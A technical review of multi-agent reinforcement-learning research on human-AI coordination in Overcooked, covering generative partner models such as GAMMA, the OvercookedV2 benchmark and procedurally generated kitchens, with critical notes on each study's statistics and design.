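*Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) applies the same idea to a single network, without a pool. In training, both players receive random reward weights for delivering soups, placing onions in pots and putting soup in dishes, and each sees only its own. In a study with 59 participants, the resulting agent, with all its reward weights set to zero, did better with people than a self-play agent. However, self-play is a weak baseline, and the study did not include HSP or FCP.

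In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a Minecraft assistant to help a person build a house when only the person knows the design. Unlike an HSP agent, the assistant shares the person's hidden reward and has to infer it, so its task is to satisfy the person's preference.

To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human builders. A model close to Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions badly, with a cross-entropy of 12.2 (lower is better), while the best clone, a model trained to imitate recorded human play, scored 1.9. But the clone completed only 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people, probably because small prediction errors built up. Adding planning to the clone raised completion to 91% and barely changed its cross-entropy, which rose to 2.0. Clones with planning also seemed to produce the best assistants.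 The clones needed human data, though only 18 recorded sessions from five people, and the comparison did not include the Boltzmann policy distribution.

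## Generative partner models: getting more from scarce human data

Recordings of people playing Overcooked are scarce. The 2019 data for Counter Circuit contain only about 18,000 timesteps, while an agent may need 100 million timesteps of practice with a partner. Any model that simulates human partners during training therefore has to learn from very few games.

A single clone mixes the habits of everyone in the data. Liang and colleagues designed a method that learns a range of partners instead, called Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation (GAMMA). It can learn from human games, simulated games or both.

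### One network, many partners

GAMMA gives the imitating network an extra input, a list of 16 numbers called z that sets the partner's style of play. The recordings don't contain these numbers, so z is a latent (hidden) variable, and the method has to infer useful values for it.

It does this with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder takes a recorded game and estimates which values of z fit the player. The decoder takes z and the game so far, and gives a probability for each possible next action. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

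E[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, game so far) ] − β · KL( q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first part is ordinary behaviour cloning with z added. In the second part, q is the encoder's estimate of z, and KL measures how far that estimate is from N(0, I), a bell curve centred on zero for each of the 16 numbers in z. The weight β scales this penalty.

The penalty pushes the games into one region, where nearby points tend to produce similar play, so a random draw from N(0, I) can produce a partner who isn't in the data. In Counter Circuit, for example, a point between cooks who carry onions around the table and cooks who leave them on it might produce a cook who does some of each. Without the penalty, the encoder could place every game at its own isolated point, and a random z would probably fall in a gap where the decoder wasn't trained.

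To train the generator on simulated play, Liang and colleagues paired the agents in an existing population and recorded 100,000 games. They then trained the final agent much as in FCP, except that they drew a new z for each episode to generate the partner, σ_z. The partner keeps the same z for the whole episode, so its style can stay consistent.

### Steering the partners towards human play

Many partners from a simulated population behave like no real person. To correct for this, Liang and colleagues fine-tune the generator (continue training it) on human games and change where the random draws are centred. The encoder converts each human game into values of z, and they draw new partners from N(z̄, I), where z̄ is the average of those values.

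Suppose z were a single number that averaged 1.5 across the human games. About two thirds of the new partners would then fall between 0.5 and 2.5, instead of between −1 and 1. The centre would move, but the draws would be as spread out as before. If people formed two distinct groups, the centre could land between them, on a style that few people use.

Fine-tuning can go wrong when there are very few games. In an early version of the experiment, with 11 human games from one kitchen, the average return with people was 104 after fine-tuning only the decoder and 34 after fine-tuning the whole generator. Liang and colleagues mark these scores as outdated, and later found that a larger β mostly solved the problem.

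### Three hypotheses and six kitchens

The first hypothesis was that an agent learns more from a generative model of a simulated population than from the population itself. The second was that the model can make good use of a little human data, alone or together with simulated games. The third was that using both would beat the best existing methods.

Liang and colleagues used three kinds of simulated population: FCP, MEP and Cross-play Optimized, Mixed-play Enforced Diversity (CoMeDi). CoMeDi, which Sarkar and colleagues developed, trains agents to play well with copies of themselves but badly with each other, so that they form different conventions.

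The tests covered the five original layouts and Multi-strategy Counter, where players can choose which soup to make and a wrong ingredient can ruin the pot. With a human proxy as the partner, adding GAMMA to any of the populations produced an equal or higher score on every layout. The gains were largest in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, which allow the most ways of working together.

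The proxy was less useful for judging the agents trained with human data, because it favours the human-aware agent. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained on both simulated and human games learned faster than the human-aware agent, but its final score with the proxy was no higher. When paired with people in the same kitchen, it scored 38 points more than the human-aware agent.

### Nine agents with 80 people

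The study comparing FCP, MEP and the human-aware agent included nine agents in all, and each participant played with them in random order. About half the participants described themselves as Overcooked novices, and people's scores rose with practice. The table gives the average returns, first for an agent trained directly with the population or clone, then for one trained with GAMMA.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit: direct / GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter: direct / GAMMA |
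|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 / 57.9 | 34.4 / 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 / 72.2 | 27.1 / 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 / 81.1 | 64.0 / 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 / 59.7 | 85.3 / 77.5 |
| MEP population and human games | – / 91.1 | – / 93.1 |

The results supported the first hypothesis. GAMMA raised the average in all six comparisons with simulated populations, and every gain was significant except the one for MEP in Counter Circuit (p = .64).

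CoMeDi's low scores in Multi-strategy Counter show that a generator cannot supply strategies missing from the agents it learns from. An onion cook and a tomato cook can leave the kitchen in a state from which neither can recover, and CoMeDi's training discourages populations that contain both. Its agents never learned to use tomatoes, so the generator had no tomato cooks to imitate.

Results for the second hypothesis were mixed. With human games alone, GAMMA raised the return by 6 points in Counter Circuit and lowered it by 8 in Multi-strategy Counter, though the drop was not significant (p = .075). There were probably too few human games for a generator to learn both the task and the range of human play.

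The combined agent had the highest average in both kitchens, as the third hypothesis predicted. It beat the best earlier method by about 20% in Counter Circuit and 9% in Multi-strategy Counter. The paper's text gives 60% and 43%, which do not match its table. In Multi-strategy Counter, its lead over the closest earlier method, the plain human-aware agent, was not significant (p = .43).

Some of the other p-values are implausibly small, including one below 10⁻¹¹⁰. Given the reported averages and standard errors, 80 people could not produce such a value if each person were counted once. As in the 2019 study, the analysis probably treated repeated observations of the same person as independent.

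### How much the human games added

Comparing the two GAMMA agents that used the MEP population gives the best estimate of what human data contributed. Adding human games raised the return from 81.1 to 91.1 in Counter Circuit and from 88.3 to 93.1 in Multi-strategy Counter. These gains equal half a soup and about a quarter of a soup per game.

Liang and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. Based on their standard errors, the first gain is about 2.8 times its standard error and the second only 1.2 times, so the second could easily be due to chance. The human data may not explain all of the first gain, because agents that used it, probably including the combined agent, also trained 50% longer. Liang and colleagues also didn't test fine-tuning and the new centre separately with people.

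Human data made a much larger difference when the simulated partners were weaker. In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent trained with a clone trained on 38 short human games scored 21 points more than the one trained directly with the MEP population. Turning the MEP population into a generator closed this gap without any human data. A few human games therefore help more when the simulated partners cover less of human play.

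### Starting from near-optimal play

GAMMA's combined version learns the basics of the kitchen from simulated games and uses the human games to correct what it learned. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) had already applied a simpler form of this idea to a single human model.

A cloned network normally starts with random weights, so it has to learn both how to make soup and how people differ from a perfect cook from the human games. Yang and colleagues instead took a self-play agent that could already cook well and trained it to imitate recorded play. They call this starting point an optimal behaviour prior. The method relies on people's play being closer to optimal than to random.

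The self-play agent had trained on kitchens drawn from about 10¹³ possible layouts. For the imitation stage, Yang and colleagues generated one 400-timestep game on each of 40 layouts, or 32,000 actions across the two players. Knott and colleagues had earlier used roughly 24,000 timesteps for a model of a single kitchen. Yang's team then tested their models on five other layouts, chosen to range from easy to hard.

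Without the prior, the clone scored zero on all five test layouts. It carried out the first steps of the job and then got stuck. With the prior, it delivered soups and came much closer to the score of the player it imitated. Letting imitation change only the last layer of the network helped a little more on the harder layouts.

The prior did not make the clone better at predicting actions. The average prediction loss on the test layouts (lower is better) was 1.60 without the prior, 1.70 with it and 1.61 with the frozen layers. The imitated player waited on half of all timesteps, and the plain clone kept its loss down by overpredicting waiting. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that always gave "wait" a probability of one half and split the rest evenly among the other five actions would score

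½ ln 2 + ½ ln 10 ≈ 1.50,

which is better than all three clones. A low prediction loss is therefore poor evidence that a human model can play the game.

Yang and colleagues next trained agents with each human model as the partner. The agents whose partners used the prior scored highest on almost all the test layouts, though sometimes by slim margins. The agent trained with the plain clone did worse than a self-play agent, so in this case training with a bad model of a person was less useful than assuming the person plays perfectly.

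### What the simulated humans leave out

A program played the human in all of these experiments. It chose the quickest next task, planned a route and took the first step, but paused at random half the time. Yang and colleagues had fitted this rate to real recordings.

They used a program because its true behaviour is known. They could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, and train an agent with the program itself to estimate the highest possible score. The program also doesn't adapt to its partner, so they could not mistake changes in its behaviour for an effect of the prior.

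The choice probably favours the method, though. Apart from its pauses, the program plays sensibly and always tries to score, so a network that starts out playing well mainly has to learn to wait. A person may prefer tomatoes, misunderstand the pots or change plans halfway through a game. Two other simulated humans, which made errors in their movements and choice of task, gave similar results in preliminary tests, but they were also versions of the same planner.

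The experiment also used only one amount of data. It shows that cloning with the prior works where plain cloning fails, but not how many more games plain cloning would need to do as well. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the prior also saves data with real people.

### Labelling human games with words

Another way to get more from the same recordings is to add information to them. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, did this with written descriptions of how people play. Their method, MIMIC, works as follows:

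1. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, receives clips of eight recorded games at a time. It writes a short first-person phrase for each that sets it apart from the others, such as one about fetching onions quickly without much precision.
2. A second network converts each phrase into a list of numbers, m.
3. A variational autoencoder learns to generate a suitable m from recent images of the game.
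4. A cloned player learns to choose actions from the current state and m. During play, the autoencoder generates a new m at regular intervals.

The researchers call m "inner speech", after a psychological theory that people guide their actions by talking silently to themselves. It plays much the same role as z in GAMMA, but m comes from descriptions in ordinary language, so a designer can type in a style of play. Describing more than 400 recordings costs about two dollars.

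Trivedi and colleagues tested MIMIC with a human proxy partner in three of the original kitchens. The table compares MIMIC's average return over 100 games with that of a clone that used the same kind of network without the descriptions.

| Layout | Clone | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 115.8 | 151.8 |
| Cramped Room, from images | 73.6 | 108.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 113.0 | 121.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 215.8 | 227.6 |

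In Coordination Ring, using a description of the other player as well raised the score to 128.6.

The gain in Cramped Room is large, at nearly two soups per game, but it is unclear how much of it comes from more human-like play. MIMIC's mix of actions matched the human recordings slightly less closely than the plain clone's in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and more closely only in Asymmetric Advantages. The researchers also tuned how often to refresh m for the best performance, an advantage the clone did not have. In a robot task, even replacing the descriptions with random numbers improved on the plain clone, so the words cannot account for all of MIMIC's advantage there.

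No people played with MIMIC. The evidence that typed descriptions can steer its behaviour comes from robot tasks. This remains untested in Overcooked, where a designer might want to request a slow cook or one who always passes onions across the counter.

### Can simulated partners supply the same information?

Human games contain information that the game's rules and rewards do not. Self-play can reveal that cooks may circulate in either direction, but not how many people prefer each direction or how often people pause. In the recordings that Yang and colleagues used, people waited on roughly 40% to 65% of timesteps, while the researchers' self-play agent never waited.

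An agent may not need to know these frequencies if it can handle every likely partner. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, tried to get more from simulated partners by searching for the ones that cause trouble. They trained a GAMMA generator on MEP games and froze it. A second network then chose values of z to maximise

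J(σ_z, σ_z) − J(σ_z, π),

the partner's score with its own copy minus its score with the agent. A partner who earns 100 points with a copy and 40 with the agent has a gap of 60 and is worth practising with. One who stands in a corner earns nothing with anyone, so the gap is zero. Because the generator is frozen, the search cannot teach its partners to sabotage the game.

In games with 40 people, this agent did not differ significantly from GAMMA without human data in Counter Circuit. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that both methods were near the maximum score there, but the 10-point gain from human games in the 2024 study makes this doubtful. In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent scored 38% more than the previous best method, while human games had added about 5% to GAMMA's score. These figures don't show which approach is better, because they come from separate studies and Chaudhary and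 colleagues did not include the version of GAMMA that uses human games.

A different group tested GAMMA in longer games with more complicated recipes in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025). In 8 of 12 combinations of population and layout, GAMMA scored higher on average with unfamiliar artificial partners than an agent trained directly with the population. It scored lower in Forced Coordination with all three populations. In that layout, an agent earns nothing unless its partner helps, and the researchers suspect that the generator produced many unhelpful partners.

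Their own method sorts the values of z into groups and, during play, tracks which group best predicts the partner's moves. Without any human data, it scored significantly higher than GAMMA in a study with 119 people. But they point out that the generator can only interpolate between partners in its training data. If no simulated cook does something that people do, a random draw is unlikely to produce it, and human games are one way to supply the missing behavior.

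Simulated training has continued to improve. Zhang and colleagues used no human data and got the best results with people among the six methods they compared, though they did not include GAMMA. The missing experiment would add different numbers of human games to a strong simulated method and test each version with people. Without it, the 10 points that human games added in Counter Circuit are a single measurement, and we can't tell whether five games would have been enough or a hundred would have added much more.

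## OvercookedV2: is the difficulty coordination or unfamiliar states?

Two separately trained agents may fail to make soup together because their habits are incompatible, or because one of them is in a state it never encountered in training. Carroll and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation for their 2019 results. Gessler and colleagues tested it by training agents on more states without adding new partners. They concluded that unfamiliar states cause most of the failures and that the original game is therefore a poor benchmark for zero-shot coordination, so they built OvercookedV2 to replace it.

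### Three ways to fail with a new partner

A gap between self-play (SP) and cross-play (XP) scores can have three causes. An agent may play poorly because its training was unstable or got stuck on a mediocre strategy. It may play well only in the situations its own habits lead to, so a plate on an unexpected counter can stop it. Or the two agents may follow incompatible conventions, so the team fails even though each agent plays its part correctly. Gessler and colleagues count only incompatible conventions as a true coordination challenge.

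A guessing game illustrates such a challenge. Alice sees a pet, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and sends Bob one of two signals, "on" or "off". Bob must guess the pet from the signal alone. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. One pair may use "on" for a cat, while another uses it for a dog. Both pairs earn 10 points, but if they swap partners, each new pair loses 10. More practice would not help Bob, because he cannot learn from the game what a new Alice means by "on".

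Alice needs a different plan when Bob is a stranger. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of the game in which Alice can also give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, or take 1 point and end the game. If both signalling conventions are equally common, signalling to a stranger earns 0 points on average, while showing him the pet earns 7.

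### The button game

Gessler and colleagues changed the guessing game so that Bob no longer needs to know anything about Alice. She now has N buttons, and each button controls two light bulbs. If she presses button a, bulb number

2a + p

lights up, where p is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Button 3 lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. An even number always means a cat and an odd number always means a dog, whichever button Alice chooses. She could not mislead Bob if she tried.

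The researchers trained ten pairs by self-play. Each pair did well together, but the agents failed with partners from other pairs. If Bob's training partner Alice always presses button 3, he only has to learn about bulbs 6 and 7. If a new Alice presses button 0, he sees a bulb he has little experience with, and a random guess earns him nothing on average.

The researchers then trained another Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob had seen every bulb, and he scored perfectly with all ten other Alices. A large SP-XP gap is therefore not enough to show that a game requires coordination.

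### Practising from positions that other agents reached

To find out which kind of failure occurs in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play on each of the five original layouts. They trained another ten for the same number of timesteps with a procedure they call state augmentation:

1. Every agent plays some games with every other agent.
2. The program saves every tenth state from these games in a shared collection. A game of 400 timesteps would supply 40 states.
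3. Each agent trains by self-play as usual, except that every episode starts from a state drawn at random from the collection.
4. The program empties the collection, and the improved agents play each other again. The whole cycle runs ten times.

Suppose an agent always goes clockwise in Coordination Ring. With state augmentation, it may begin an episode facing a player who was carrying a dish counterclockwise. A copy of the agent controls that player from then on, so the agent learns to continue from a position that a different policy helped create, but it never practises with a different policy.

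The table shows average returns over 500 episodes per pairing. The share of the gap closed is the reduction in the gap divided by the original gap, so for Coordination Ring it is (118 − 71)/118, or 40%.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play: SP / XP | Gap | Added states: SP / XP | Gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 | – |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 | – |
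| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 | 40% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 | 87% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 | 58% |

Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages had almost no gap to close. Gessler and colleagues think these kitchens have so few good strategies that agents from separate training runs learn to play in much the same way.

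The 40% for Coordination Ring understates the improvement because the added states also helped agents play with their own copies. Some found strategies worth about 300 points, which widened the gap between self-play and cross-play scores again. The cross-play score more than doubled, to within 16 points of what the ordinary agents earned with their copies. No pairing on any layout still failed completely.

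### How far the conclusion reaches

The remaining gaps are large, at about three and a half soups per game in Coordination Ring and two in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues point out that Counter Circuit is bigger than the other kitchens, so agents can still meet states that the collection missed. For Coordination Ring, they mention the two equally good strategies. Agents that prefer opposite directions do have incompatible conventions, even if each has practised getting out of a head-on meeting.

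Gessler and colleagues argue that this kind of clash should be rare in a game where both players see everything. Each player can work out a good joint plan from the current state, whatever happened before, so they fail only if their plans conflict immediately. But two players can easily pick conflicting plans in a corridor one tile wide.

The test also favoured the augmented agents, because the added states came from games among the same ten agents that later took the cross-play test. Each agent had practised in the kinds of positions its test partners would put it in. All ten drew on the same collection of states, which may have led them to form similar habits. Strict zero-shot coordination requires separate training, so the procedure is useful for diagnosis but is not itself a solution. A cleaner test would train two groups of ten, each with its own collection, and pair agents across the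 groups.

The size of the gap also varies between studies. When Kang and colleagues trained ordinary self-play agents on the same layouts, they found gaps of 246 in Coordination Ring, 190 in Forced Coordination, 126 in Counter Circuit and 66 in Cramped Room. In Forced Coordination, their agents earned only 10 points in cross-play, while Gessler and colleagues' agents earned 138. Calling any layout easy or hard based on one group's agents is therefore risky.

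Forkel and colleagues explain the gap differently, although Jakob Foerster is an author of both papers. PPO usually gives agents a small bonus for acting unpredictably, and the entropy coefficient controls its size. Earlier Overcooked studies that Forkel and colleagues know of set it to at most 0.1, and Gessler and colleagues used 0.04 in the test above. Forkel and colleagues tried values up to 0.5, with 48 training runs for each, and had each agent always take its most probable action at test time. As the coefficient rose, cross-play scores approached self-play scores, and in some kitchens they were still improving at 0.5.

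They argue that a large bonus stops agents from making arbitrary choices between equivalent options. They prove that, in an idealised form of training, every run arrives at the same policy once the bonus exceeds some threshold, so no conflicting conventions can form. But the bonus also makes agents act more randomly, so they visit more states during training. The Overcooked results fit both explanations, and no experiment has yet varied one factor without the other.

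No people took part in the experiments by Gessler and colleagues, so the 2-point gap in Cramped Room does not show that agents can work well with a person there. The agents released in 2019 sometimes stalled. In an appendix, the researchers accept that the original game was a challenging test of ad hoc teamwork, in which partners vary more in skill and strategy. Their criticism therefore applies much more to tests of separately trained agents than to earlier studies of how agents work with people.

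### Which conventions people follow

If everyone cooked in much the same way, conventions would matter little in practice. Sarkar and colleagues looked for differences in how people played with an agent trained using their CoMeDi method.

CoMeDi rewards its artificial partners for playing badly with each other, which they can exploit through sabotage. An agent can put a plate in an odd place at the start, check whether its partner reacts as a copy would, and sabotage the game if not. Two agents with the same cooking strategy would then look incompatible. Sarkar and colleagues prevent this with "mixed-play". Each episode starts with a stretch of random length in which each player's moves come from either the new agent or an earlier one. The episode then switches to self-play without warning, and the agent earns its reward from that point on. Because the agent can't be sure that it is playing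 with a stranger, sabotage risks lowering its own reward.

The researchers trained eight conventions this way, then trained one agent to play well with itself while imitating all eight. They compared it with a self-play agent, an agent trained with the same method but without mixed-play, and one trained on partners that merely choose different actions (ADAP).

The 25 paid participants, recruited through Prolific, played first in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring. In each kitchen they played two solo games and then two 40-second rounds with each agent in random order. The table shows the average number of soups.

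| Agent | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| ADAP | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |

CoMeDi's lead over the other three agents was significant in both kitchens. In Coordination Ring, it also beat an expert human, who averaged 3.25 soups with a separate group of eight people (p = .045), although eight people is a small sample.

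To identify people's conventions, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the eight artificial ones and applied it to 5,000 observations from CoMeDi's games in Coordination Ring. In 2,349 of them, the classifier gave one convention a probability above 50%. Going by each person's most frequent match, 20 people followed convention 1, three followed convention 8 and two convention 3. In Cramped Room the split was 16, 8 and 1. Nobody kept to one convention throughout. One player in Coordination Ring matched convention 8 in 65% of the clear cases and convention 1 in 27%.

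This is evidence of variety, but it has limits. More than half of the observations had no clear match, and the agent's moves influenced all of them. The classifier can only sort people into conventions that artificial agents developed. Different conventions can also be compatible. People were more divided in Cramped Room, for example, yet Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap between agents there.

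Some of the results even support the view that the difficulty is unfamiliar states. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed Convention 1, which is also the convention that plain self-play learned. If clashing conventions were the main problem, the self-play agent should have worked well with most of these people, but it came last.

The effect of mixed-play also suggests that unfamiliar states are part of the difficulty. Like state augmentation, mixed-play starts self-play from positions that a different agent helped to create. Training on eight conventions without it added 0.4 soups to the self-play score in Coordination Ring, and mixed-play added another 1.2. Some of that gain may come from removing sabotage, but practice in more varied states probably contributed too. Knowing several conventions and coping with unfamiliar states both seem to help agents work with people,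 but this study cannot separate their effects.

### A kitchen with a hidden recipe

OvercookedV2 is meant to make coordination necessary even for agents that can handle any state. It has several ingredients, and a block on the map shows the recipe the team must cook. Players see only nearby tiles, up to two away in the main experiments, so one player may know the recipe while the other does not. The recipe changes at random after each correct delivery. A wrong soup loses as many points as a correct one gains, so a player who guesses between two recipes gains nothing on average.

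Players also start at random positions. If everything began and continued the same way each time, two agents could memorise one sequence of moves and ignore what they saw, so limiting their view would make no difference.

Gessler and colleagues' agents needed memory and a better network to learn these kitchens. With the new network, agents scored about as well on limited-view versions of the original layouts as earlier agents had with a full view. In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, all the new agents used both pots, which earlier agents often failed to do. Some of the earlier agents' habits may have come from weak training rather than conventions.

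The new layouts form three families, each with a simple and a larger version.

**Grounded Coordination** has the same structure as the cat-and-dog game. One player sees the recipe and the other has to cook it. The informed player can press a button that shows the cook the recipe for a while, but pressing it loses points. This penalty gives self-play agents an incentive to invent a signal instead, such as leaving an ingredient on a certain counter. With a stranger, the button is safer.

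**Test-Time Protocol Formation** has no such button, but the players can see whether a delivery was correct. Suppose the informed player puts an onion on the counter, and the cook delivers onion soup, which is correct. Both players now have a reason to take that signal to mean onion soup for the rest of the game. A fixed policy is not enough here, because strangers have to agree on signals as they play.

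In **Demo Cook**, players get neither the button nor the delivery signal. The informed player can start the right soup, and the partner has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that go into the pot.

### Cross-play in the new kitchens

Gessler and colleagues tested ordinary self-play, state augmentation, FCP and Other-Play. Other-Play trains an agent with a copy of itself, but randomly swaps the two recipe ingredients in what each player sees. Its objective is

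E[ J(φ₁(π), φ₂(π)) ],

where φ₁ and φ₂ are separate random relabellings of the same policy π. Suppose Alice steps left to mean onion. In half of the episodes, the swaps make her "onion" Bob's "broccoli", so the signal fails in training just as it might with a stranger. The designer has to know in advance which labels are interchangeable.

The table shows average cross-play returns for ten training runs of each method.

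| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test Time Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test Time Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

The self-play agents scored roughly 145 to 195 points when paired with copies of themselves. With partners they hadn't trained with, they scored below zero in the first four kitchens. They misread each other's signals and kept delivering the wrong soup.

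FCP scored best in those four kitchens, but its highest score was worth only about two soups. Its small gaps are misleading because it also earned just 22 to 95 points with its own copies, and an agent that never cooks would have no gap. Gessler and colleagues built each FCP pool from eight training runs and think a larger pool might do better.

Other-Play improved on self-play in every kitchen, but its scores stayed far below those of self-play agents paired with copies of themselves. One reason may be that swapping ingredients leaves some conflicts in place. An agent can put out an onion to mean "cook onions" or to mean "cook the other ingredient". Both rules still work when the ingredients are swapped, but two agents that follow different rules will get every recipe wrong.

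State augmentation was meant to show that practice in more states is not enough in OvercookedV2, and in Grounded Coordination Ring and Test Time Simple it left the gap slightly larger. In Demo Cook Simple, however, it cut the gap by 61%, from 138 to 54, which is a larger share than in the original game's Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. By the standard that Gessler and colleagues applied to the original game, much of the difficulty in Demo Cook Simple also comes from unfamiliar states.

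### Results from 2026

Later work on Demo Cook Simple found another source of failure. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces MATE, which adds a form of shared attention to Other-Play. At each step, an agent receives a map of the tiles its partner's network was focusing on, limited to the area it can see. Training also rewards the agent for focusing on the objects its partner is about to attend to. The scores are averages over 12 training runs.

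| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 167.6 | 104.2 |
| Other-Play | not given | 116.8 |
| Self-play with a high entropy coefficient | not given | 125.3 |
| MATE | 143.3 | 132.2 |

Other-Play scored well over twice its 2025 score of 47 points. Benintendi and colleagues attribute this to a change in what the agents see. The 2025 agents saw their surroundings as part of a map of the whole kitchen, which let them form habits tied to particular tiles. The new agents see a small picture centred on themselves. Scores on a layout built to test communication therefore also depended on how agents represented their position.

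MATE scores only 15 points higher than Other-Play, about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, and only 7 points higher than self-play with a high entropy coefficient. The two players' views overlapped for only 262 of the 400 timesteps, which limited how much attention they could share. All the partners were AI agents. A person has no attention map to send, so a version for people would need a substitute, such as eye tracking.

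In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can adapt to a partner over many games. They trained two kinds of transformer, AD and DPT, on recordings of agents learning to play with 80 artificial partners. Each transformer takes its recent history with a partner as input and should improve as that history grows, without further training.

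With unfamiliar scripted partners on the six new layouts, AD and DPT did little or no better than an agent that moved at random. AD averaged 8.1 points per game, while DPT and the random agent both averaged 7.4. In Test Time Wide, the two trained agents scored −7.9 and −15.9, below the random agent's 0. Returns stayed flat over 100 games with the same partner, and longer histories and larger networks did little to change this.

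Most of the points came from the partners. In four of the six kitchens, the most capable scripted partner earned 35 to 40 points even alongside the random agent. In those same kitchens, AD and DPT scored zero with the two least capable kinds of partner. AD and DPT failed to adapt, but it is unclear from the scores alone whether they misread their partners or could not cook from the positions those partners left them in.

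## Training across many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues guessed in 2019 that self-play might be good enough for playing with people if a single agent had to work on any layout. Testing this requires many kitchens in which two players can make soup.

### Generating kitchens that work

Random tiles often make a useless kitchen. Counters may close off the only pot, or there may be no serving window. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, solved this by repairing each kitchen. They wanted to show that the map alone can change how well a person and a robot coordinate, so they needed kitchens that differed widely but still looked like a designer's work. Their generator has three parts:

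1. A generative adversarial network, which learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data, studies 77 kitchens based on levels of the commercial games, plus their mirror images.
2. A repair program makes the cheapest set of changes that leaves the kitchen playable. Moving an object by one tile costs 1 and deleting it costs 20, so most objects survive.
3. A search algorithm looks for kitchens that lead to different kinds of teamwork, such as ones where a single player does nearly everything.

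The repair program treats reachability as a flow of water from one player's starting tile. Every floor tile, every station and the other player must receive one unit. For each tile,

supply + inflow = demand + outflow,

and the outflow is zero wherever an object blocks movement. Water can therefore enter a pot's tile but not leave it, just as a player can use a pot but not walk through it. If counters close off the pot, no water arrives and the program has to change the map. It also requires one or two of each kind of station, and at most six stations in all.

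These rules exclude some solvable kitchens. They require that one player be able to walk to the other, which would rule out Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where counters keep the players apart.

In the user study, 27 people played in 12 generated kitchens with a robot that used the same planning algorithm throughout. The person and the robot were active at the same time significantly more often in the kitchens the researchers had picked for high fluency (p < .001). They also divided ingredients and orders less evenly in the kitchens picked for uneven work. A robot's performance in one kitchen is therefore a poor guide to how it will coordinate in another.

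*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, does not check whether its kitchens are solvable. Its generator places up to 15 walls, the two players, and one or two of each kind of station, either at random or as a trained network directs. Another tool edits existing kitchens by adding or removing walls and moving stations. The researchers found that about a quarter of the random kitchens were unsolvable, meaning that no sequence of actions could deliver a soup, so an agent could learn little about cooking in them. Many others required long, inefficient routes.

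### How badly agents do on new maps

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) measured how the number of training levels affects agents' performance. They trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 generated levels of Overcooked and three other games, then tested them on 100 new levels of each. Scores on the new levels rose with the number of training levels, while scores on the training levels tended to fall slightly.

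Agents that train in only one kitchen can fail completely in others, even after practice with varied or erratic partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* reports tests of FCP and Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T), a form of self-play that makes the partner partly random and trains the agent to predict its partner's actions. Agents trained with either method on one of the original layouts scored zero on all 100 new ones.

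Generating kitchens does not automatically solve the problem. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained agents for about 400 million steps with four ways of choosing kitchens. Domain randomisation draws them at random. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) returns to kitchens that seem useful for learning, and ACCEL also edits them. PAIRED trains a network to design kitchens in which some agents do much better than others, so the network gets no reward for a kitchen that no agent can solve.

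The table shows the average returns when the agents played with copies of themselves. The 32 test layouts in the last column include mirrored, rotated and squeezed versions of simple kitchens.

| Training kitchens | Five original layouts | 32 other layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| PLR | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| The five original layouts themselves | 216.8 | – |

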